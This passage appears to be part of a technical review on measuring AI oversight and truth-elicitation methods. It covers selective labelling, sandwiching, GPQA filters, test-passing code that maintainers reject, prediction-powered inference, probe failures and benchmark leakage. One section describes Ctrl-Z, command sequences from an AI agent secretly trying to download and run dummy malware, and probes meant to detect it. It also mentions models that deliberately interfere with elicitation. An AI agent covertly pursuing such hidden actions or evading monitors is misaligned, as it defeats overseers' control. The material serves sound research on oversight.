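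The covariance is positive when judges do better on the items that are easier to label. Suppose 60% of items are checkable, and judges are right on 90% of those and 55% of the rest. The evaluator reports 90%, but the true success rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 55%, or 76%. The covariance is 0.084, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the inflation of 14 percentage points. The evaluator doesn't know the 55%, so without further assumptions the true rate could be anywhere from 54% (judges wrong on every uncheckable item) to 94% (right on every one).

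If labelling is unrelated to success, the covariance is zero and missing labels only make the estimate less precise. The covariance can also be negative. For example, a company that investigates code changes only after an outage will mostly label changes that reviewers were wrong to approve, so its reviewers will look worse than they are.

Selection can inflate a score even when the test set contains every kind of case. Suppose easy, medium and hard cases are equally common, and judges are right on 95%, 80% and 50% of them. Experts can label 90% of the easy cases, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones. The judges' accuracy is then 87% on the labelled cases but 75% on all cases. Weighting each labelled case by 1/π, where π is its probability of being labelled, corrects this estimate if the labelled hard cases resemble the unlabelled ones. Weighting can't correct the estimate in the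 earlier example, because π is zero for 40% of the cases there.

Researchers on automated decisions call a related difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, where outcomes are known only for the defendants whom judges release. The paper's method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the cases of the most lenient judges, where most outcomes are known, and has the model deny release to more defendants until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The evaluator then compares how many defendants released by the model and by the stricter judge failed to appear. This works only if lenient and strict judges receive similar cases.

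*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data record everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, then π, the probability of observing the outcome, is zero for that kind.

### Experts above the judge

Evaluators of oversight techniques obtain correct answers in six main ways, and each tends to leave out different cases.

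| Source of the answer | Main cost | Cases it tends to leave out | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who know more than the judge | Expert time | Questions that divide or defeat the experts | Experts often reject the answer key |
| Information hidden from the judge | Low | Cases where the judge has all the facts but can't follow the argument | Judges do well without the hidden information |
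| Tools that only the AI has | Low | Cases that no tool can settle | Judges could do the same work by hand |
| Automatic checks | Writing the checks | Work whose quality is hard to test by program | People reject outputs that pass |
| Waiting for outcomes | Delay | Cases the judge rejected; slow or hidden harm | Outcomes exist mainly for approved cases |
| Experts who mark each error | More expert time than a simple verdict | Errors that experts overlook | Experts mark different errors |

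Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets its correct answers from experts. The model must be more capable than the judges but less capable than the experts, who give no help and only mark the results at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a chat model that is now very old. Participants could question the model while answering 100 exam questions from MMLU or 100 questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The QuALITY stories ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

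| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

No experts took part. Bowman and colleagues marked the answers with the datasets' own answer keys, and the 90% figure for MMLU is only what the benchmark's creators assumed a committee of experts would score. The participants' confidence could not have replaced the keys, because when their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

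Bowman and colleagues also selected the judges. On each task, one of the five participants scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and beat the model. The researchers left these two out of the results because sandwiching requires judges who know less than the model, but they acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the model's help makes no difference.

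A time limit is one way to create a gap between judge and AI without hiring experts. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues write that researchers have also hidden information from the judge, such as the passage a question is about, or used a weaker model as the judge. In their own small experiment, they used 100 questions from a set of grade-school mathematics problems and gave some debaters a calculator that the judge did not have.

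These handicaps are easy to impose, but the help judges need to overcome them may differ from the help they will need in deployment. A judge who can't see a passage may need only a true quotation from it, and a judge without a calculator may need only a single multiplication. An engineer reviewing a proof outside their field may have the full text and every tool and still not see which step fails. A weaker model comes closer to this lack of understanding, though its mistakes may differ from a person's.

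### What GPQA's filters keep

GPQA, a set of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was designed to meet the conditions for sandwiching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes how people did on it. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the right field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after leaving out questions they later recognized as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes on average and could search the web, but scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

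GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, contains the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. Each question has one settled answer that a specialist can reach alone and an outsider usually can't, so these questions are a good test of whether a technique can pass specialist knowledge on to a judge.

The filter excludes many cases that a reviewer of AI research would meet, including questions on which experts disagree, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and questions with several acceptable answers. It also removes cases that most non-experts get right, so testing on Diamond shows little about how often a technique leads judges to abandon correct verdicts.

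When both experts make the same mistake, the filter's effect depends on whether the question's writer makes it too. If the writer knows the right answer, the filter removes the question, even though oversight beyond human ability is meant for exactly this kind of question. If the writer is also wrong, the filter keeps the question with a wrong answer in the key, and a technique that leads judges to the truth will lose marks.

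Because the filter uses the two experts' answers, those experts score 100% on Diamond by construction. Measuring how much experts know about these questions requires new experts. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 validators, most with PhDs, review the Diamond questions. They marked seven of the 198 as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the original question writers. They also changed the answer choices for 19 questions, most often because their experts could not write an adequate deceptive argument for any existing wrong answer. A dataset built this way therefore leaves out questions whose wrong answers are hard to defend, which would be the easiest for a judge.

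### What automatic checks miss

Software tests are an attractive source of ground truth because they take almost no effort to rerun. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human review of the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed all the original developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions in full and found none ready to merge.

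The contrast between 38% and zero is less dramatic than it looks, because only four of the 15 reviewed submissions had passed the tests. None of the four was ready to merge, but the true share of test-passing code that is ready could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The faults in these four submissions are more informative. One had an error in its core function, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that repairing a test-passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

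METR also limited its tasks to those for which the original developer had written tests, and notes that these may be more clearly defined than ordinary programming work.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade patches (proposed code changes) for real software issues. Four maintainers, who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The newest of these models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer recent.

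The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower before it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

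The tests seem to reject valid patches only rarely. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. They rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported issue. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had no chance to revise after feedback, as human developers usually do.

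The gap means that the answer key used to test an oversight technique may be wrong. If tests alone decide which patches are good, a judge who always agrees with the maintainers will be marked wrong on about half of the patches that pass. An evaluator could then discard a technique because it helped judges notice faults that the tests don't cover. Using a single maintainer's decision as the key would cause a similar but smaller problem, since maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

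### Waiting for outcomes

Sometimes later events show the correct answer. A forecast comes true or fails, other researchers repeat an experiment, or a released code change causes an outage. These outcomes do not depend on an expert's opinion, but they arrive late and are often available only for cases that were approved.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI model with its loan officers. If the officers had granted a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right, but there were no records for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have granted. Similarly, a change rejected in code review never runs. A company can reduce this problem by running a random sample of rejected changes in a copy of its software.

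Even after a faulty change is approved, the fault may not show. A hole in a login system that nobody has exploited yet looks the same in the records as sound code. The evaluator has to decide in advance how long to wait for faults to appear, and must not treat "no fault seen in 60 days" as proof that there is no fault.

### Marking the error as well as the verdict

A judge may reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. If items are labeled only "correct" or "flawed", that counts as a success, but the judge's method may fail on the next item. A shorter conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five groups of data in which experts checked long solutions and, in most cases, described the errors. One group includes Lojban, an invented language.

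| Dataset | Subject | Items kept / total | Where the flawed reasoning came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 / 319 | GPT-4's answers to exam questions, most of which it got wrong |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | 382 / 396 | Model drafts, most of which experts then revised |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics and related fields | 190 / 190 | Errors that GPT-4 inserted into correct solutions |
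| Python650 | Programming | 1,266 / 1,296 | GPT-4's arguments about correct and faulty programs |
| CELS | Law, surgery, Lojban | 372 / 452 | Model arguments for opposite answers |

These counts understate how much selection took place. Modified TheoremQA appears to have lost no questions, but the original dataset had 800, and only 187 had detailed expert solutions. Recchia and colleagues then removed those with mistakes, sketchy explanations or unsuitable inserted errors. That left 95 questions, 12% of the original 800, each with one correct and one flawed solution.

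Labeling the medical questions took a lot of expert time. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed GPT-4's reasoning, each spending a median of 29 minutes per question. At that rate, two reviews of 319 questions take about 300 hours. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the clinicians, most of whom had trained for practice in the UK, may have followed different standards from the American exam. Recchia and colleagues flagged these questions as unreliable and left them out of their main results.

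If a technique gives the right verdict on 80% of the 222 remaining questions, its accuracy on all 319 could be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

Labels can also depend on what experts know about the experiment. For the last 170 medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 had done badly on this set. The one clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the official answer key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The clinicians who shared the second review showed no significant change. It is safer for experts to record their own answers before they see the model's.

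AI models tested on these datasets were better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying what. On one Python650 task, models judged whether an argument about a program was right, and the best model had an F1 of 0.97. When the argument was wrong, the best model identified the same problem as the expert 77% of the time. On arguments that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, the best model did so 40% of the time and a human expert 26%. The low human score suggests that many of these arguments have more than one defensible criticism, so a mismatch with the expert's description is not always a mistake.

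The medical results also show a problem for sandwiching, which needs an expert who is better than the model. The best model separated correct solutions from flawed ones with an F1 of 0.94, while a single clinician scored 0.55. Recchia and colleagues note that a panel of clinicians might have done better. But one clinician could not serve as that expert, and models have improved since. Researchers can still use such datasets by pairing a strong model with a much weaker judge and relying on the existing labels, but new labels at this level will require larger panels or more time.

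Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws they inserted, like other planted errors, may differ from the errors that deceptive models or models trained to win debates would make.

### Partial remedies

An evaluator can spend part of the budget on **labeling a random sample of the hard-to-check items**, doing whatever it takes to settle each one, such as hiring several experts for days or rebuilding an experiment. In the example with 60% checkable cases, suppose the evaluator labels 600 of those and finds that judges were right on 90%, then draws 50 of the other cases at random and finds that judges were right on 28. The estimate for the whole population is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 56%, or 76.4%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 82%. Without the 50 extra labels, the evaluator could only place the success rate between 54% and 94%.

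The experts may still be unable to settle some of the 50 cases. If they settle only 40, and judges were right on 23 of those, overall success lies between 72.4% and 80.4%, before allowing for sampling error. The evaluator shouldn't replace the ten unsettled cases with easier ones, because that would reintroduce the selection for checkable cases.

An evaluator who can't get the missing labels can at least publish the lowest and highest success rates possible, whatever those labels turn out to be. Assumptions narrow this range. If judges do no worse on the uncheckable cases than guessing between two answers, and no better than on the checkable ones, the success rate in the original example lies between 74% and 90%. The lower limit would be too high if many of the uncheckable cases misled judges into doing worse than guessing.

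Comparing two techniques requires fewer labels. Suppose judges using debate and judges using consultancy reach the same verdict on 850 of 1,000 two-choice questions. Both techniques are right or both are wrong on those 850, so only the other 150 affect the difference in accuracy. If experts settle 120 of these and find debate right on 75 and consultancy right on 45, debate leads by 30 questions. The 30 unsettled questions could shift that lead by up to 30 either way, so debate's advantage is between 0 and 6 percentage points. The bounds that Ben-Michael and colleagues derived for human and AI decisions, and that D'Amour explains, rest on the same principle. In the loan example, the uncertainty comes only from applicants whom the officers refused and the model would have accepted. This approach measures the difference in accuracy between two techniques but not the accuracy of either one.

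**Combine a few expert labels with many model labels.** Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. An AI grader estimates whether the judge's verdict was right on N items, and experts determine whether it was right on a separate random sample of n items, which the grader also marks. If f is the grader's label and y is the expert's,

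estimate = (average of f over the N items) + (average of y − f over the n items)

The second term corrects the grader's average error. Suppose the grader marks 85% of verdicts as right on 10,000 items. On 400 others, it marks 84% as right and experts mark 76%, so the correction is −8 points and the estimate is 77%. If the grader wrongly marked 10% of the 400 as right and 2% as wrong, the standard error is about 1.7 points. With the 400 expert labels alone, it would be 2.1 points, and reaching 1.7 without the grader would take about 615 expert labels.

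The gain depends on how often the grader agrees with the experts. If the grader is poor enough, the combined estimate is less precise than an estimate from the expert labels alone. Later versions of the method limit this loss by giving the grader's labels less weight.

The experts' sample must come at random from the same population as the grader's items, including the ones that are hard to check. If experts label only checkable items, the correction removes the grader's errors on those and leaves its errors on the rest. Suppose the grader is accurate on checkable items but marks every verdict on the other 40% as right. The correction will then be zero. In the example with 90% success on checkable items and 55% on the rest, the estimate will be 94% instead of 76%.

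**Disputed items are worth keeping, with graded labels.** In the CELS data, reviewers split on 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%). Recchia and colleagues labeled these sentences "ambiguous" and kept them in the dataset, but left them out when scoring models. Reviewers sometimes disagreed for reasons other than carelessness. For example, one Lojban reviewer objected to 18 questions because of a grammatical rule that Lojban speakers themselves dispute.

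An evaluator can keep items that experts disagree on by giving each verdict credit equal to the share of experts who support it. If two reviewers split evenly on 18% of the sentences and judges are right on 90% of the rest, the overall score is 0.82 × 90% + 0.18 × 50%, or 82.8%. Both "correct" and "flawed" earn half credit on the disputed sentences, so these sentences don't help compare techniques until more experts have reviewed them. Recording why the experts disagree is also useful. If one of them overlooked a fact, further discussion may produce a firm answer, but if they apply different standards, the evaluator has to choose the one the deployed judge is supposed to follow.

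## Dataset properties that inflate elicitation results

A test set with a correct answer for every item can still make an elicitation method look better than it is. Many of these methods work only if truth is the clearest difference among the items, and benchmark developers tend to write such items. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack three common features of benchmarks: truth as the most salient property, a training set balanced between true and false examples, and a definite answer to every question. No method they tried did reliably well on any of the three.

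### The methods

Each method had to give every statement a truth score, starting from the base version of Llama 3.1 (8 or 70 billion parameters), which is now an old model. The unsupervised methods also received unlabelled examples of the task.

Two of the methods use prompts. **Zero-shot prompting** asks the model whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". **Bootstrapped prompting** adds the model's own answers to the prompt as examples, has the model label the statements again, and repeats the process for several rounds. It is related to the search for mutually predictable labels described in the first section, but takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

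The other methods use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it processes text. The researcher writes each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations for both versions. The researcher then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from each "No" version, which removes most of the difference due to the last word. A statement's truth score is the difference between the probe's outputs for its two versions. The methods differ in how they choose the weights.

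- **Contrast-consistent search (CCS)** chooses weights that give the two versions confident and opposite scores.
- **PCA**, or principal component analysis, uses the direction in which the differences between versions vary most.
- **The easy-to-hard probe** learns its weights from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- **Ensembles** combine 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. One kind reverses any probe that disagrees with the ensemble so far on most examples. Another gives more weight to probes that rank the easy statements well.

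The unsupervised probes benefit from the correct labels in two ways. A probe can split statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Canavan and colleagues follow earlier work and use the labels to choose the orientation with the higher AUROC, so even a random probe can't score below 0.5. They also take activations from the layer where CCS did best on a labelled dataset. Someone without labels would have to make both choices differently, and the wrong orientation would turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

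### Consistent labels that are not true

The concern about salient features comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They examined the quantity that CCS minimizes, which for each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe assigns to the "Yes" and "No" versions being true. The first term is zero when p⁺ + p⁻ = 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0. A probe that tracks truth perfectly therefore scores zero, which is the best possible score.

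But a probe that tracks anything else can also reach zero loss. Under any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether they contain an even number of words, a probe can assign p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to one group and the reverse to the other. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any probe has a counterpart with the same loss and arbitrary labels. These proofs show that such probes exist, but not whether training will find them.

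In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, unsupervised probes often learned an irrelevant feature of the prompts. One experiment used film reviews that the probes could normally sort into positive and negative. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the 50 CCS runs separated the two words perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and became equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

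Another experiment described Alice's general attitude without stating an opinion on each item. Almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's view of texts about companies, and the rest mostly did not. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so an evaluator who ran CCS once could have got either result.

### A cue stronger than the truth

Canavan and colleagues extended this to more methods and more realistic cues. They gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics dataset, then added a cue favouring one of the two at random.

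| Added cue | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor gave this solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Following a cue that favours the right solution half the time gives 50% accuracy. If a method that is normally 85% accurate follows the cue on a share q of items, its accuracy becomes (1 − q) × 85% + q × 50%. A loss of 10 points therefore means that the method follows the cue on about 29% of items. The same method would lose no accuracy on a test set where the cue was right 85% of the time, and would gain accuracy on one where the cue was always right.

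That example also suggests a defence of the methods. Real professors get grade-school problems right far more than half the time, so it is reasonable for a model trained on ordinary text to defer to them. The experiment breaks this natural correlation by making the professor's answer random, and Brunswik objected to factorial designs for breaking correlations in this way. The 10-point loss shows that the methods can track something other than truth, but it doesn't estimate the loss in a deployment where the cue is sometimes informative.

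Two other datasets contain naturally occurring cues. LIAR consists of political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Every method produced labels that matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked for leaning, and all except the ensembles of principal components still did when it asked for accuracy. For Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

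Most methods produced answers to a different question even when the prompt was clear. Neither remedy was reliable, since the ensembles that worked on LIAR failed on Civil Comments. A normalization technique designed by other researchers for this problem made no appreciable difference on the professor test.

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient. They don't measure salience separately but infer it from which feature the methods followed, so the explanation is partly circular. It would be more useful if evaluators could measure salience in advance and predict which datasets would cause trouble. Until then, they have to guess which features might compete with truth and check whether the labels correlate with them.

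### Training sets with few bad examples

A developer who trains a method on unlabelled data cannot know how many of the examples are true. In security work, nearly all of them may be harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance with Ctrl-Z, a collection of command sequences from an AI agent that was either doing an assigned task or secretly trying to download and run a dummy malware file. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training set and measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones in a separate test set.

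| Safe share of training set | Easy-to-hard probe, 70B model | Easy-to-hard probe, 8B model | Other methods, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 for CCS with the 8B model |
| 99% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 at most |
| 100% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 at most |

The easy-to-hard probe has the same score in every row because it never uses this training set. With the larger model, training on statements about numbers worked better for detecting malware than training on unlabelled command sequences. With the smaller model, it worked worse than CCS on balanced data, so the advantage may not hold in general.

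The way the researchers built the dataset may also have affected these scores. In the source experiment, a security system sometimes replaced the agent's command with one from a weaker model. After filtering, 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one such command, and none of the malicious ones did. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's style would rate a safe sequence as safer than a malicious one 58% of the time and tie them the other 42%. Its AUROC would be 0.58 + 0.42/2, or 0.79, which is higher than most of the real methods scored. There is no evidence that any method used this clue. An evaluator could test for it by removing the safe sequences that contain these commands and scoring the methods again on the remaining sequences, roughly 960 safe and 1,150 malicious.

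*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post by the same team (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), attributes the low scores on balanced data to salient features such as answer length. But the paper's appendix describes safe and malicious sequences as similar in length. Length could still interfere with a probe without separating the two classes, though the post reports no test of this.

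On GSM8K, however, CCS and PCA did as well as on a balanced set, or better, when every solution in the training set was wrong. This is surprising because every "Yes" version is then false and every "No" version is true, so the normalization step, which subtracts each group's average, should remove the information about truth along with the last word. The same argument applies when every solution is right, and in that case CCS and PCA did get significantly worse. Nobody has explained the difference. A lopsided training set is therefore a reason to test a method again, but doesn't by itself show that the method will fail.

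Canavan and colleagues suggest that roughly labeling the training set with zero-shot prompting and then resampling it could restore the balance. They note that the rough labels could themselves follow a salient feature.

### Questions without an answer

Benchmark questions nearly always have an answer, whereas a model helping with research will meet questions that it cannot settle or that have no objective answer. A good method would give these a middling score. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and compared how widely the scores spread on each. Their measure is

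relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of scores on the mathematics items, P is the set of scores on the political opinions, Var is the variance, and μ is the mean. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 4 and the opinion scores have a variance of 0.2 around the same mean, relative confidence is about 95%, which is close to ideal. If both have a variance of 4, relative confidence is 50%, because the method's confidence is the same on political opinions as on mathematics.

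Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. Some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, so a developer who tested only on questions with known answers would have seen nothing wrong. Bootstrapped prompting marked all politically liberal answers as correct.

A low score can also occur because the method has learned to distinguish politics from arithmetic. Suppose the opinions again have a variance of 0.2, but their mean is 6 points away from the mean of the mathematics scores. Relative confidence is then only 18%. Some of the unsupervised probes did learn this distinction, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and encouraged this mistake. A harder and more useful test would mix answerable and unanswerable questions on one subject in the same format, such as mathematics problems with and without enough information to solve them.

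Their study is also limited on all three properties because it leaves out fine-tuning, weak-to-strong training, and models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

### Leakage and imitation in weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, the student may also do well for reasons that will not hold later. Burns and colleagues named two such reasons. The first is **pretraining leakage**, the concern from the first section that many of the test tasks had already appeared in the students' pretraining data.

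The second is **imitation saliency**. Future models will be very good at predicting what people think because they learn from so much human writing. Given human labels, such a model could reproduce human judgement, mistakes included. Today's students have no similar practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues found signs that larger students may be even worse at it. Weak-to-strong training may therefore succeed partly because students fail to copy errors that they would copy from people.

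Suppose a supervisor labels 80% of examples correctly, and a student trained on correct labels would reach 95%. If the supervisor's errors look random to the student, the student may ignore most of them and reach 92%, for a PGR of 0.8. If the errors follow a rule that is easy to learn, such as a common misconception, the student may reproduce the labels exactly and score 80%, for a PGR of 0. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases. An evaluator can check for this by measuring how often the student repeats the supervisor's errors, and by using labels with mistakes people really make.

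To test whether weak-to-strong generalization depends on leakage, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a stronger model whose pretraining included no class labels. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require direct exposure to labels in pretraining.

General knowledge from pretraining seems to help students outperform their supervisors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from successive points in pretraining, as students. A smaller model from the same family labelled which replies were more helpful or harmless, and each student learned to predict this from those labels. The earliest students failed to beat their supervisors, later ones overtook them, and performance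 then levelled off and fluctuated.

For Pythia, the failures include roughly the first 15 saved versions, which cover only about the first 3% of pretraining because the developers saved more often at the start. Success also correlated more closely with how easily a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the model's activations than with the usual pretraining loss. For Pythia on harmlessness, how easily the probe could read the concept explained about 90% of the variation between versions.

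These results fit Burns and colleagues' concern but can't settle it, because a later version has both learned more about language in general and been trained on more text that resembles the test items. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to pretrain otherwise identical models with and without that text. Yao and colleagues tested only preference tasks, so the results may differ for mathematics or code.

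### Test questions in the training data

The crudest form of leakage is the presence of test items in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models for this by giving each a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then letting it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The study counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the question, any options and the reference answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

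| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA main set (science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One model even reproduced a typing error from HumanEval. Researchers often use GSM8K and GPQA to test oversight techniques, and Canavan and colleagues built several of their datasets on GSM8K. Their Llama models were not among the four, so these figures don't show that their results are contaminated, but they do mean an evaluator can't assume that a new base model has never seen the test.

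This invented example shows how leakage affects a weak-to-strong result when half the test items are in the strong model's pretraining data.

| Items | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 60% | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |
| New | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.50 |
| All | 60% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 0.82 |

When test items have leaked into the student's training data, a hint from the supervisor is enough to make the student recall answers it has memorized. Results on new items are a better guide to how well elicitation will work on tasks that nobody has solved, because those tasks have no known answers to memorize.

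The matching rule is strict, so a model with no matches may still have seen the items, or paraphrases of them. The rule may also occasionally overcount. All four models had match rates of 13% to 14% on WinoGrande, whose sentences come in nearly identical pairs, and the study doesn't treat those matches as leakage.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculates each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first of the four models to last. Its HumanEval score falls from 100 to under 4. This adjustment is harsh, because the model could surely have solved some leaked problems without having seen them. For elicitation research, it would be better to drop leaked items from every score, including the ceiling.

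Altering test items is another way to check for memorization. The study ran two coding agents on 89 familiar programming tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. Success fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Memorization could explain the drop, but so could the altered tasks being harder. Running the same comparison on a model that predates the original tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

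### When the supervisor's data differ from the student's

Most weak-to-strong experiments split one dataset at random. The supervisor model learns from one part and labels another, so the material it labels is familiar. Human supervisors may have to judge unfamiliar material, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the AlexNet experiment with and without a distribution shift. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, AlexNet was 54.9% accurate, a student trained on its labels reached 66.8%, and a student trained on correct labels reached 74.5%, so the first student closed about 61% of the gap. When AlexNet labeled corrupted images instead, the student ended up worse than AlexNet for 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption tested.

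The student gained little on other shifted image data. Its accuracy rose from 43.8% to 46.8% on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, where the ceiling was 94.8%, and fell from 26.2% to 25.7% on satellite images from different years.

The results on text are less clear. In these experiments, models judged the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and the shift was to reviewers the supervisor had not seen.

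| Student | Reviewers | Weak supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Familiar | 69.7% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 31% |
| Llama 8B | New | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | Familiar | 67.7% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | New | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |

Llama improved on its supervisor by about half a point with both the familiar and the new reviewers, and Qwen improved by more with the new reviewers (1.4 points) than with the familiar ones (0.9). The students trained on new reviewers also had more examples, which may have helped them. PGR still fell sharply under the shift because the gap between supervisor and ceiling grew. An evaluator should therefore publish the supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies alongside PGR.

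Jeon and colleagues offer a remedy, RAVEN, in which the student learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. Training starts with examples on which the supervisors all agree. On the three shifted image datasets, RAVEN raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 51.5% with three supervisors, still far below the ceilings.

#### Unequal shares of unusual cases

A random split hides another problem. If most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background and a minority have land, a model can learn to look at the background instead of the bird. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines what happens when the share of minority cases differs between the labelled data that trained the supervisor and the unlabelled data that trains the student. A random split makes the two shares nearly equal, so it can't show the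 effect of a difference.

They derive the answer for a simplified regression problem. Call the minority share l in the supervisor's labelled data, u in the student's unlabelled data and t in the test set. In the case most favourable to the student, with plenty of unlabelled data and a way of representing the groups that is unrelated to the supervisor's, the errors are proportional to

supervisor: p + (t − l)²R
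student: 1 + (u − l)²R

R measures how far apart the majority and minority groups are for the supervisor, and p, which is at least 2, measures how complicated its representation of the groups is. With p = 2, R = 20, l = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 2.2. If the student's data also have a minority share of 0.4, the student's error is 1, well below the supervisor's. If that share is 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, and extra unlabelled data will not bring it below 2.2.

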